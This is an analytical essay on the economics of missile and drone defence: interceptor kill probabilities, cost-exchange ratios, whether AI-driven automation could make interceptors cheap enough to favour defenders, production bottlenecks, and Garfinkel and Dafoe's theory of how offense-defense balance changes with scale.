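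Concentrating an attack also works against a defense with several sites. For mobile missiles, Wilkening multiplies the number of interceptors by (S + M − 1) / M, where S is the number of defended sites and M is the attacker's number of missiles per launcher. In his example, North Korea has 100 missiles that can reach Japan, and four sites defend the country. If the defense fires four interceptors at each missile, it needs 400 when the attack is spread evenly across the sites. If North Korea has ten missiles per launcher, it can fire at most a tenth of them in one day, the multiplier is 1.3, and Japan needs 520 interceptors.

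This result depends heavily on the assumption that launchers are scarce. Iraq had about 15 missiles per launcher in 1991 and never fired more than 6% of its arsenal in a day. An attacker with one launcher per missile could fire all 100 missiles at a single site, and by the same rule Japan would need 1,600 interceptors. So an attacker can raise n by building more launchers, without adding missiles.

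### Shots that fail for the same reason

All of the arithmetic so far treats misses as independent. Armstrong shows the effect of correlation using two missiles that each have a 50% chance of hitting. Both miss 25% of the time if they are independent, 35% of the time at a correlation of 0.4, and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. The average number of hits is the same in every case, but the higher the correlation, the less the second missile reduces the chance that both miss.

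Wilkening handles this by splitting the chance of destroying a weapon into two parts:

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − P)^n]

P(track) is the chance that the defense detects and follows the weapon, recognizes it as a warhead and passes the information to the interceptors. If any of these steps fails, every shot at that weapon fails. With P(track) = 0.95 and P = 0.7, an average of 13.6 out of 100 weapons get through if the defense fires two shots at each, and 5.8 get through if it fires four. More shots cannot reduce the average below 5.

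Large salvos make this worse for a defender that cannot let any warhead through. Wilkening's goal is an 80% chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack, and no number of interceptors can achieve it if P(track) is below 0.978. Even at 0.99, the defender cannot reach 80% against more than 22 warheads. Pimpale's scenario, in which a few dozen warheads survive a first strike, falls in this range. Against 30 warheads, unlimited interceptors and 99% tracking give a 74% chance that none gets through.

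Separate layers of defense can help if their sensors and interceptors don't share weaknesses. Two layers that each stop 97% of warheads would together stop about 99.9%, with roughly a 90% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100. Wilkening notes that there are few ways to test for shared failures under realistic wartime conditions.

A defender can misjudge the kill probability, and the error then applies to every shot. After the 1991 Gulf War, the first claims put the Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles at 96%. Wilkening gives a later estimate of 9% to 25% per interceptor, possibly less. The Iraqi missiles were badly built, and they swerved and shed fragments that acted as accidental decoys. At those rates, a 91% chance of a kill would take between nine and 26 independent shots, and these shots were probably not independent. Deliberate decoys raise the number of interceptors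 needed further.

Even an accurate average P can understate how many weapons get through. Suppose planners expect P = 0.7, but the enemy's weapon is equally likely to be one against which P is 0.9 or one against which it is 0.5. If P were really 0.7, four shots per weapon would let 0.8% through. Averaged over the two possibilities, they let 3.1% through, almost four times as much. Almost all of that comes from the 0.5 case, in which every interceptor is worse than expected, so testing against realistic targets may be worth more than adding another interceptor per weapon.

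### What this does to the price

The table gives rough numbers for premise 3, assuming independent shots, one round of fire and no limit on launchers or radars. It holds the expected number of leakers at 9 while the attack doubles. The last column applies Pimpale's prices after automation, $1 million for a missile and $100,000 for an interceptor, to the second hundred weapons.

| Kill probability | Interceptors for 100 weapons | Interceptors for 200 weapons | Interceptors per added weapon | Cost-exchange ratio for added weapons |
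|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 112 | 323 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 543 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 356 | 912 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 679 | 1,747 | 10.7 | 0.94 |

At these prices, the ratio was 10 with one interceptor per missile. Once the extra interceptors are counted, it falls below 5 even for very good interceptors and below 1 for poor ones. To break even on the added weapons, the interceptor's price must fall from Pimpale's original $10 million by a factor of 21 at a kill probability of 0.9, 34 at 0.7 and 107 at 0.3. The table's prices assume a hundredfold cut, which Pimpale uses only as an illustration. He expects a cut of roughly tenfold, which is too small to break even in any of the three cases.

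Cheaper interceptors can also make defense more expensive if they are less accurate. Halving an interceptor's price while its hit rate falls from 90% to 50% raises the cost of offsetting an added missile from about $211,000 to $278,000. Two rows of the table require more than four shots at each of the 200 weapons, which exceeds Wilkening's limit. At a kill probability of 0.3, four shots at each weapon would let about 48 of the 200 through, however cheap the interceptors are.

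The size of the attack matters less than interceptor accuracy as long as the defender can launch everything it needs. At a kill probability of 0.7, doubling the attack again, from 200 weapons to 400, lowers the ratio for the added weapons only from 2.9 to 2.7. Once the launchers and radars reach capacity, though, each added weapon gets through unless the defender buys more launchers and radars.

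## How automation changes the price and output of interceptors

In Pimpale's example, even interceptors that hit 90% of the time had to become 21 times cheaper for the defender to break even on the second hundred missiles. Premise 1 is that automation can cut prices that much and produce interceptors in large numbers. Weapons factories were cutting costs long before AI, and their history gives some idea of how unusual such a cut would be.

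### Learning rates

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the average cost of an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the number built doubled. That percentage is the learning rate. American defense analysts usually apply it to the cost of each successive unit, according to Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues (2025), in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?* Their formula is:

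Y = A × X^b

Y is the cost of unit number X, and A is the cost of the first unit. The exponent b is the base-2 logarithm of one minus the learning rate, so a 10% learning rate gives b = −0.152.

Suppose the 1,000th interceptor costs $4 million and the learning rate is 10%. The 2,000th then costs $3.6 million, the 4,000th $3.24 million and the 8,000th $2.92 million. Each 10% cut takes twice as many interceptors as the one before, and the cost falls to $2 million only at about the 96,000th.

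Measured learning rates vary a lot. In *Do Production Rates Really Matter?* (2017), Brent Johnstone, a cost analyst at Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3, reviewed the main studies. One of them, by John Bemis, covered 20 American weapons and components and found an average learning rate of 23.5%, excluding two systems whose costs rose with output. Rates ranged from 12% to 33% for the eight aircraft, and were 15% and 34% for two missiles and 5% and 12% for two radars.

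Some of that apparent learning comes from faster production, which spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units each year. When Bemis separated the two effects, cost fell by an average of 16% for each doubling of the total ever built and 17% for each doubling of yearly output. A similar study of four tactical missiles by Cox and Gansler found only 10% and 5%. The two effects are hard to separate because total and yearly output tend to rise together, and in six of Bemis's 20 cases one of the two estimates showed cost rising with output. Ahern and colleagues add that the saving from faster production lasts only as long as the factory maintains the higher rate.

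If Lockheed triples both its yearly output of PAC-3s and the total number it has ever built, these averages imply that the price of a $4.2 million interceptor would fall to roughly $3.3 million at Cox and Gansler's rates or $2.4 million at Bemis's. That is a cut of 23% to 44%, far less than premise 1 requires.

American military production in the Second World War gives clearer evidence of whether higher output lowers costs. In ordinary markets this is hard to tell, because falling prices also raise sales, but wartime orders followed the needs of the battlefield. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) found that labor hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles fell by about 20% with each doubling of output, while the total unit cost of more than 500 products fell by only about 7%. Roughly half of the decline in costs came with the passage of time, regardless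 of a factory's own output.

Lafond and colleagues suggest that the gap between 20% and 7% arose partly because the labor data come mostly from the fast-improving aircraft industry, and partly because manufacturers bought more machinery. Automation can cut the hours needed to build a weapon without cutting its cost by nearly as much.

| Evidence | Learning rate | Increase in total output needed to halve the cost |
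|---|---|---|
| 20 weapons and components, output only | 23.5% | 6 times |
| The same systems, separating out yearly output | 16% | 15 times |
| Four tactical missiles, separating out yearly output | 10% | 87 times |
| Wartime labor hours | 20% | 8 times |
| Wartime total unit cost | 7% | about 1,200 times |

*Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) quotes a study which found that forecasts based on early production miss by about 25% in either direction, even under good conditions. More importantly, the historical rates describe factories that improved step by step. AI might also cut the cost of the first unit, which would shift the whole curve down. So the historical rates don't refute premise 1, but they mean that AI would have to supply most of the price cut, because higher output alone would not.

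### Which costs automation can reach

An interceptor's price pays for several kinds of work, and AI and robots can reduce different parts of it.

| Part of the cost | What AI could reduce | What robots could reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Software, circuits, drawings, analysis | Little | Experiments |
| Testing | Planning, data analysis, paperwork | Some handling of equipment | Flights, targets, time on test ranges |
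| Overhead | Contracts, finance, legal work, compliance | Little | Buildings, some management |
| Parts | Suppliers' design work and paperwork | Suppliers' manual work | Materials, specialized chips and optics |
| Assembly | Scheduling, quality records | Most handling and inspection | Machinery, energy |
| Launch equipment | Design of radars and launchers | Some construction | Concrete, steel, site work |

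To estimate the size of these parts, Pimpale used the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies whose rockets resemble large interceptors. Research and development took 28% to 48% of their spending, and overhead 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% was the cost of revenues, which covers building and launching rockets, including technicians, factory engineers and purchased components. Pimpale considers the first two categories mostly intellectual work that AI could do, and the third a mixture.

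Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much this could save. If automation reaches a share p of the cost and makes that share s times cheaper, the fraction of the original cost that remains is:

(1 − p) + p / s

The shares add up to 100%, so the company that spent 28% on research and development must be the one that spent 51% on building and launching. If AI made research and overhead free, that company's total spending would fall by about half, to 51% of its original level. The other company, which spent 31% on building and launching, would see a fall of a little over threefold. For spending to fall tenfold, building and launching would also have to become about five times cheaper at the first company and three times cheaper at the second.

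This still overstates the effect on the cost-exchange ratio, which uses marginal cost. Much of a launch company's research goes into its next rocket and isn't needed to build another copy of the current one. Pimpale similarly notes that Rocket Lab's reported $5.7 million cost per launch includes research for future designs.

He replies that the price of a part often includes much of the cost of its supplier's research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost a few thousand dollars. Most of the rest pays for development and testing, spread over very few sales. AI could cut those costs, which would lower the marginal cost of whatever uses the part.

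But mass production also lowers the development cost per interceptor. Suppose a seeker, the sensor that guides an interceptor to its target, costs $1 billion to develop. Spread over 500 interceptors, that is $2 million each, and AI that cut development costs by 90% would save $1.8 million per interceptor. Spread over 10,000 interceptors, it is only $100,000 each, and the same AI would save $90,000. The savings from AI and mass production overlap, so multiplying them together would count some of the money twice. Cheaper development also helps the defender by making it affordable to replace a design more often.

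### Pimpale's forecast for ground-based interceptors

Pimpale's most detailed forecast is for Ground-based Midcourse Defense interceptors, which cost about $70 million each according to 2011 congressional testimony. He expects the price to fall to about $3 million, a 23-fold reduction, compared with his general estimate of roughly tenfold.

He credits part of this to better management. He suspects that a company like SpaceX could build the same interceptor without AI for perhaps a quarter of the price, or about $17.5 million. AI would then have to cut the price to about a sixth of that. He estimates the rocket at $1 million to $2 million by starting from the $7.8 million launch price of Rocket Lab's small Electron rocket and removing most of the cost of intellectual labor. He expects similar savings on the kill vehicle. The remaining cost would be mostly materials and the people who build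 the interceptor and run experiments.

Each interceptor also needs a silo, which costs about $21 million. Pimpale expects this cost to change little because most of it is for manual labor and materials. An interceptor and its silo now cost $91 million together. A $3 million interceptor would cut the total to $24 million, a factor of 3.8, and a free one would cut it to $21 million, a factor of 4.3. Once interceptors cost $3 million, any further large savings would have to come from cheaper silos.

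Pimpale proposes grouping interceptors in batteries that share the cost of an installation. If ten interceptors could share one $21 million installation, each would cost $5.1 million including its share, about one-eighteenth of today's cost. The defender could still fire only as many as the installation can launch while warheads are within reach, so sharing may save money against small attacks but fail against large ones.

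Better software could reduce the cost of destroying a warhead as much as cheaper hardware could. Pimpale thinks AI could readily improve the kill vehicle, because the vehicle depends heavily on software and engineers can test it without a full rocket. Each current interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting, so four independent shots give about a 96% chance of destroying a warhead. If each interceptor had an 80% chance, two shots would be enough. At $24 million per shot, that would cut the cost per warhead from $96 million to $48 million without any change in manufacturing.

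His main doubt is about manufacturing. He thinks AI is well suited to designing a cheap interceptor, but mass production depends on practical know-how that workers have often never written down. The speed of production lines would then set the schedule, however quickly AI finished the design.

### Patriot and THAAD production

Patriot production shows how fast a well-funded program can grow today. Lockheed delivered 380 of the newest PAC-3 interceptors in 2023 and 620 in 2025, when its contract required 550, according to Defense Archives' *Pentagon seeks over 300% increase in PAC-3 MSE production from Lockheed Martin*. The company aims for 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, which would take growth of about 26% a year from 2025, slightly less than the 28% it averaged between 2023 and 2025. But its investments so far support only 750 a year by 2027, and reaching 2,000 from there would take growth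 of nearly 40% a year.

Demand does not limit the plan to triple PAC-3 production, since the war with Iran used up much of the American stock and 17 other countries operate Patriot. Tom Karako, a missile-defense expert at CSIS, said the target probably reflects "the limits of the possible" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin announce plans to triple PAC-3 production*, 2026).

Neither the US government nor Lockheed Martin seems to have planned for the price of a PAC-3 interceptor to fall several-fold. In July 2026 the government raised the value of its seven-year PAC-3 contract to as much as $58.62 billion, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced. Even if that bought 2,000 interceptors a year for all seven years, a rate Lockheed does not expect to reach until the end of 2030, they would average about $4.2 million each, the same as in the Ukrainian sale. The final price could be lower, because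 the contract value is a maximum and may cover more than finished interceptors.

Lockheed expects employment at its plant in Camden, Arkansas, which assembles the PAC-3, to rise from 1,200 to about 1,850 while capacity triples, so each worker would produce roughly twice as many interceptors. But final assembly is a small part of the price. If each of the 1,200 workers cost $150,000 a year, Camden labor would come to about $290,000 for each of the 620 interceptors delivered in 2025, or 7% of a $4.2 million price. Replacing all of those workers with free robots would save no more than that. Cutting the price much further would require automation throughout the supply chain.

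The Pentagon also plans to quadruple production of interceptors for THAAD, a system that destroys ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot. Lockheed has a $35 billion, seven-year contract to make them and has started constructing a building in Troy, Alabama. It plans to spend $8 billion to $9 billion through 2030 to modernize more than 20 American plants for these and other munitions. The PAC-3 and THAAD plans are both for capacity, and actual output will also depend on parts and orders.

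### Low-cost missiles

Newer companies are trying to design interceptors that are cheap from the start. Frankenburg Technologies, an Estonian startup founded in 2024, makes the Mark I, a missile about two feet long that weighs less than 2 kilograms. It has a range of about 1.2 miles and can engage drones flying at up to 370 miles per hour. The company describes it as much cheaper than a Shahed drone.

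At the end of 2024, Frankenburg planned to make several hundred missiles a week by autumn 2025. Defense Express' *How Fast Can Cheap Interceptor Missile Against Jet-Powered Drones Go From Idea* reports that the missile was flying reliably by the summer of 2025, but production had not begun that autumn. In December it destroyed a fixed-wing drone for the first time, about 13 months after active development began. By September 2026 the company had moved it into production, roughly a year behind plan.

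Thirteen months is very fast for a new missile, and a year's delay is modest for a weapons program, but the delay would matter in Ukraine, where the target changes quickly. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month, or 36,000 a year. If "several hundred" means 300 a week, Frankenburg's original goal comes to about 15,600 missiles a year. An American firm plans capacity for 12,000 of its low-cost Vespid interceptors a year (Vivdych, 2026, *Planned capacity of 12,000 interceptors a year, under 100 seconds to target*). If both companies met their goals, they would make fewer than one interceptor for each jet drone, even before counting misses. Ukraine's own interceptor drones add to the supply.

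A short range also shifts part of the cost of defense from missiles to launchers and sensors. If each missile can reach 1.2 miles, a defender needs at least 25 launch positions to cover a 60-mile line without gaps, each with a launcher and some way of detecting drones. The defender's cost-exchange ratio could therefore be below 1 even if each missile costs less than its target, particularly if the drones cross the line in one place and most positions never fire.

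### Bottlenecks

A factory can build only as many missiles as its scarcest part allows. Suppose a plant can assemble 2,000 missiles a year, but its suppliers can deliver only 1,000 rocket motors and 1,500 seekers. The plant can then build 1,000 missiles a year, and doubling the number of robots on the assembly line would not increase output.

Rocket motors are a scarce part for many missiles, and only a handful of American suppliers make them, according to *The Arsenal of Democracy* in the Texas National Security Review. L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, won a $4.7 billion deal to help raise Patriot output (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). Seekers are another constraint. In October 2026, Lockheed gave Boeing a contract to expand production of PAC-3 seekers, worth about $14.7 billion according to Australian Defence Magazine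 (*Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*, 2026).

Warheads also need specialized materials, although explosives are less of a problem for the PAC-3, which destroys its target mainly by hitting it. Small missiles such as the Mark I carry warheads, so they need explosives as well as motors. Chips and optics may take longer to automate than most parts. Pimpale assumes in his estimate for interceptors in orbit that these components will stay expensive even after AI does most of the intellectual work.

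AI cannot eliminate the time that test flights take. A program can analyze a failed test in minutes, but someone still has to build another missile, prepare a target and wait for a place to fire it. Frankenburg was launching test missiles by February 2025 but did not hit a fixed-wing drone until December. Simulation could reduce the number of flights, but engineers need flights to find out whether they can trust it.

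Suppliers also need a reason to expand. *The Arsenal of Democracy* recommends multiyear contracts, because a subcontractor that builds a production line for one year's orders may be left with an idle plant. The Pentagon has begun signing seven-year agreements, including deals in August 2026 to speed up critical missile parts, but the money still depends on Congress each year (Giangreco 2026, *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production*). Lockheed's agreement shifts some of the risk to the government, which would reimburse companies for certain one-time costs if it changed the plan, according to chief executive Jim Taiclet (Defence Industry Europe, *Lockheed Martin CEO Jim Taiclet outlines how new U.S. Department of War*).

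Skilled workers can be scarce even when money is plentiful. Boeing hired 32,000 people in 18 months during the 1990s as it tried to double airliner production, and in 1997 it had to halt two production lines temporarily. Decades earlier, when Boeing began building the 747, fewer than half of its recruits became normally productive, and labor hours per aircraft rose as output grew. Johnstone uses both cases to show that rapid expansion can raise costs for months.

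One of the better arguments for automation is that a working robot or AI system can be copied without years of training. Pimpale adds that defense companies must hire people with security clearances, which shrinks the pool of workers and raises wages, whereas an AI system would need clearing only once. If he is right, AI could speed up the expansion of production as well as lower the eventual price. To build the first automated line, manufacturers would still have to acquire the know-how he worries about.

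### What AI has contributed so far

Little of the recent growth in output can be credited to AI. Defense Archives attributes significant investments in PAC-3 production to extra funding that Congress approved to support Ukraine and Israel. Taiclet described Lockheed's effort in July 2026 as one of "investment, hiring and facility upgrades". He has also said that suppliers will expand through new technology, automation and training, but that is a plan and doesn't specify how much of the work AI would do.

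The evidence from design is also indirect. Pimpale considers software the most mature use of AI in engineering, circuit design less developed, and the design of physical parts more speculative, because the models available when he wrote often made mistakes about physical objects. He also cites an index by Edward Felten and colleagues that ranks industries by their exposure to AI and puts aerospace manufacturing at about the 70th percentile. But an industry can rank high on the index and still spend most of its money on materials and tests, so high exposure doesn't necessarily mean large savings.

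A stronger test would compare the labor hours or price of the same missile before and after a factory adopted AI. Frankenburg's 13 months doesn't provide that comparison, and a small missile, private money and urgent demand could explain the speed without AI. The doubling of output per worker at Camden is still a forecast, and it could come from ordinary machinery and larger batches.

### Factories as targets

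An attacker that can destroy the interceptor factory doesn't have to outspend the defender. Lockheed assembles the PAC-3 in Camden and makes some components in Dallas and Lufkin, Texas, according to American Machinist's *Lockheed Tripling Patriot Missile Output*. At 2,000 interceptors a year, a six-month shutdown would mean 1,000 fewer interceptors, worth $4.2 billion at current prices. Camden's distance from Russia and Iran protects it from drones and shorter-range missiles launched from those countries, but not from sabotage or a cyberattack, and an automated plant has more software to attack.

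Splitting production between two plants would halve the loss from one successful strike but give up some savings from experience and scale. If the plants learned nothing from each other, the rates that Cox and Gansler found imply that each interceptor would cost about 17% more, or some $1.4 billion more a year for 2,000 interceptors. At Bemis's rates, the increase would be 43%, or $3.6 billion a year. With four plants, each interceptor would cost 38% more than with one plant at Cox and Gansler's rates and about twice as much at Bemis's.

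In practice, plants share drawings, machines and experienced staff, so the penalty should be smaller. When a second company began making the Sparrow, an air-to-air missile, its learning rate was about 13%, compared with 15% for the first. AI might reduce the penalty further if one plant's software could pass improvements directly to the others.

A second plant would be expensive insurance even at $1.4 billion a year. It would save 500 interceptors, worth $2.1 billion, each time a strike closed one plant for six months. Based on purchase price alone, it would pay for itself if such strikes came at least once every 18 months. In a war, the missing interceptors could be worth far more than their purchase price because of the damage they would have prevented, but the defender has to build the plant before knowing whether there will be a war.

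Lockheed is considering PAC-3 production in Europe, and an executive named the German company Diehl as a likely partner, according to *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe* (Sprenger, 2026). A German line would reduce dependence on the Camden line but would be within range of more Russian weapons. It would also need its own air defenses, since Russia could concentrate an attack on it. If both lines relied on the same seeker factory, destroying it would stop both once their seeker stocks ran out.

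Production of interceptor drones is relatively easy to disperse because small workshops can assemble them from common parts, and losing one workshop has little effect on output. A highly automated plant tends to concentrate expensive machines in one place, and they may take months to replace. The cheapest way to build interceptors in peacetime may therefore be a poor choice when factories are under attack.

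## What happens when both sides automate

Missile and attack-drone factories can use the same AI and robots as interceptor factories. Premise 2 of the argument for a shift toward defense is that attackers gain less from this automation than defenders do.

### Equal savings cancel

In the cost-exchange ratio, A / (n × D), A and D are again the costs of one attacking weapon and one interceptor. If automation removes a fraction a of the attacker's cost and a fraction d of the defender's, the new ratio is:

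R_new = (1 − a)A / (n × (1 − d)D) = R × (1 − a) / (1 − d)

When a and d are equal, they cancel and the ratio doesn't change.

Suppose automation cuts the cost of an interceptor by 80% and the cost of a missile by 50%. The ratio of missile cost to interceptor cost then improves for the defender by a factor of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. At Pimpale's starting prices, the interceptor falls from $10 million to $2 million and the missile from $1 million to $500,000, so the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The defender still pays four times as much per weapon as the attacker, despite saving 16 times as many dollars on each one.

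The table gives the factor by which the ratio changes for other combinations.

| Saving on the interceptor | Missile cost unchanged | Missile 50% cheaper | Missile 80% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Pimpale's example needs a factor of 10 to break even. If missiles become 50% cheaper, interceptors therefore have to become 95% cheaper.

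Once automation has removed most of the cost on both sides, small differences in what remains change the ratio of missile cost to interceptor cost a lot. If 10% of the missile's cost and 5% of the interceptor's remain, the ratio doubles, and if those shares are reversed, it halves. In the long run, the ratio would depend mostly on costs that AI and robots can't remove, such as propellant, metal and specialized chips.

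### Which weapons have more cost to automate

Automated mass production could probably remove more cost from missile interceptors than from the missiles they stop. Interceptors need more sensors, and much of their price is for engineering spread over few units. A Shahed drone is much simpler, and Russia builds thousands of them, so the development cost per drone is small.

The cost of launch sites reduces this advantage. Pimpale's forecast for a ground-based interceptor and its silo implies a combined saving of 74%. If the attacker's missiles became 50% cheaper, the ratio would improve for the defender by a factor of about 1.9. Some of the attacker's costs are also hard to reduce, since each added nuclear missile needs a warhead and a silo or mobile launcher.

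For cheap drones, automation may instead favor the attacker. A $3,000 interceptor drone is already a simpler machine than a $35,000 Shahed, so automation has less cost to remove. AI could still reduce the defender's spending on pilots.

Drone makers on both sides also use similar commercial motors, cameras and chips, so a cheaper part helps both. But the same dollar saving is a larger share of the cheaper weapon's price. If a $200 camera became free in both weapons, the interceptor drone would be 6.7% cheaper and the Shahed 0.6% cheaper, and the Shahed would go from 11.7 to 12.4 times the interceptor's price. The same saving would favor the Shahed over a $4 million Patriot interceptor, because the Shahed is the cheaper of those two.

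Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst, argues in *Swords and Shields* that autonomous weapons may be cheaper for defenders, because defensive weapons don't have to move and can be designed for a known battlefield. This is true of mines and fixed guns, but an interceptor has to catch its target and often needs to be faster than it. His other argument, that defenders can arrange the ground they control to confuse an attacker's machine vision, fits interceptors better.

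The attacker can also spend its savings on better weapons. When the attack in the earlier example grew from 100 to 200 weapons, the defender needed 3.4 interceptors per added weapon at a kill probability of 0.7 and 5.6 at 0.5. If AI helps attacking weapons dodge well enough to lower the kill probability from 0.7 to 0.5, the 2.5-fold improvement shrinks to about 1.5-fold. If it falls to 0.3, the defender ends up worse off than before either side automated.

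### Who gets the technology first

A defender that automates first gains for a while, even if both sides eventually save the same percentage. Pimpale's scenario depends on this, and he expects it to take two to five years.

Leads in AI models have recently been shorter than that. American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps between four and 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found instead that the performance gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), and that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. Unlike Epoch AI, it also found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

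The gap varies by task. In July 2026, the British and American governments published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported. On broader measures, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on December 3, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

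Moonshot publishes the weights of its models, the numbers needed to run them, so countries without a leading AI lab can use them too. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months overall, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, which is closer to factory work. AI scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so even the models that trail are improving quickly.

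A rough calculation shows how much a lead of this length is worth. Suppose automation cuts the defender's costs by a factor of k, at a steady percentage rate over T months, and the attacker follows the same path L months later. While both costs are falling, the ratio is above its starting value by a factor of:

k^(L / T)

If automation cuts costs tenfold over two years and the defender has a seven-month lead, Pimpale's ratio rises by a factor of about 2, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the cut takes five years, the factor is only 1.3. If it takes two years but the lead is 14 months, the factor is 3.8. When the defender's costs stop falling, the attacker's catch up and the ratio returns to 0.1. The defender gets the full factor of 10 only if its lead is as long as the transition.

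This assumes that both sides turn better models into cheaper weapons equally quickly, which is doubtful. The Stanford index puts China ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global (2026). If the hard part of automation is the unwritten know-how that worries Pimpale, a country with more robots and more experience using them could overtake one with slightly better models. The American lead could still grow if AI speeds up AI research or if the government uses models that the labs have not released, and Pimpale's argument depends on something like that happening.

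Weapon designs spread too, as Russia's adoption of an Iranian drone shows. A defender that found a much cheaper way to make rocket motors would have to keep it secret from an attacker that also needs them.

### Why growth matters when the ratio stays the same

If automation cuts both sides' costs by the same proportion, the cost-exchange ratio stays the same, but both sides can build more weapons. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, applies Jevons's paradox to cheap drones. The paradox is that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people often use more of it in total.

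In the earlier example, 9 of 100 missiles got past 200 interceptors. If both weapons become 90% cheaper and neither budget changes, 1,000 missiles face 2,000 interceptors and 90 get through. That is ten times as many as before, even though the cost of a missile relative to an interceptor hasn't changed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe developed a general theory of how such growth shifts the balance between offense and defense. It starts from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success might mean the territory captured or the number of missiles that hit. Investment can be measured in dollars, in capabilities such as soldiers, or in the welfare each side gives up.

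Older definitions often treated the balance as a single number. If an attacker needed $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the balance 3 to 1. That implies $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which may be false. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the balance vary with the defender's investment and measure it in two ways:

Ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

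Success-from-a-ratio = F(D / R*, D)

The ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the least the attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success, S*, such as 10 missiles hitting. Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does at a chosen ratio, R*, of the defender's investment to the attacker's. Both measures rise when attacking gets easier, whereas the cost-exchange ratio falls. They also use total investments, not the cost of one more weapon.

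If either measure rises as the defender's investment grows, growth favors offense. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, it rises at first and later falls.

### A ground invasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion shows how this can happen. A front has N points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which it will choose, so it spreads its D soldiers evenly. At most M soldiers can usefully fight at one point, because a denser force gets in its own way and makes an easier target for artillery. The attacker loses B soldiers for each defender it eliminates, and it fills as many points as it can to the limit. At each of those points, the number of attackers who break through is:

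M − B × D / N, or zero if this is negative

This example has ten points, a limit of 10,000 soldiers per side at each point, and B = 2. The table shows the outcome when both armies are the same size, along with the ratio-for-success for a breakthrough of 8,000 soldiers.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through | Attackers needed for 8,000 to break through | Ratio-for-success |
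|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 1.25 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 1.5 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 | Impossible | 0 |

When armies are small, the attacker has the advantage because it can concentrate its forces while the defender has to guard everything. As both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can attack more points. But the defender's line also thickens, and at 50,000 soldiers each point has enough defenders to stop the largest force that can fit there.

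The Normandy landings of 1944 worked partly because Allied deception made the German army guard many beaches. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that much larger forces on both sides could have let the Germans defend every plausible landing site comfortably.

The defender closes the front completely when D reaches N × M / B, which is 50,000 here. With 100 points to guard, the defender would need 500,000. This result also depends on the limit on how many attackers can crowd into one point. Without it, 50,000 attackers could meet 5,000 defenders at a single point and 40,000 would break through, and that number would keep rising as the armies grew.

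### The four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe then generalize from points on a front to any set of routes that an attack can take. They show that four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, although it can also occur without them:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender covers a route as fully as possible, the attacker achieves almost nothing on it.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every route as fully as possible.
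- Gap exploitation: at some lower level, the attacker covers at least one route much better than the defender and is likely to get through.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails on every route, and something worthwhile if it succeeds on any one.

With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. Gap exploitation and aggregative success let it achieve something once investments grow, but local defense superiority, defensive saturation and aggregative success eventually bring its success back to about zero.

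For missiles fired at a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe think every condition holds except defensive saturation. An intercepted missile can't hit the ship, any hit does damage, and imperfect interceptors leave gaps. Saturation would require something like a wall of interceptors around the ship. They doubt this is feasible because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy each other. They conclude that missile defense probably favors the attacker more as both sides' arsenals grow, and illustrate this with the Washburn–Kress formula.

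The defender's cost penalty stays fairly small even for very large attacks. To let only 9 missiles through at a kill probability of 0.7, the defender needs 2 interceptors per missile against 100 missiles and about 5.9 against 10,000, so a hundredfold larger attack worsens the defender's average cost-exchange ratio by a factor of about three. But 5.9 interceptors per missile exceeds Wilkening's limit of four shots per target, and the defender would have to control 59,000 interceptors at once.

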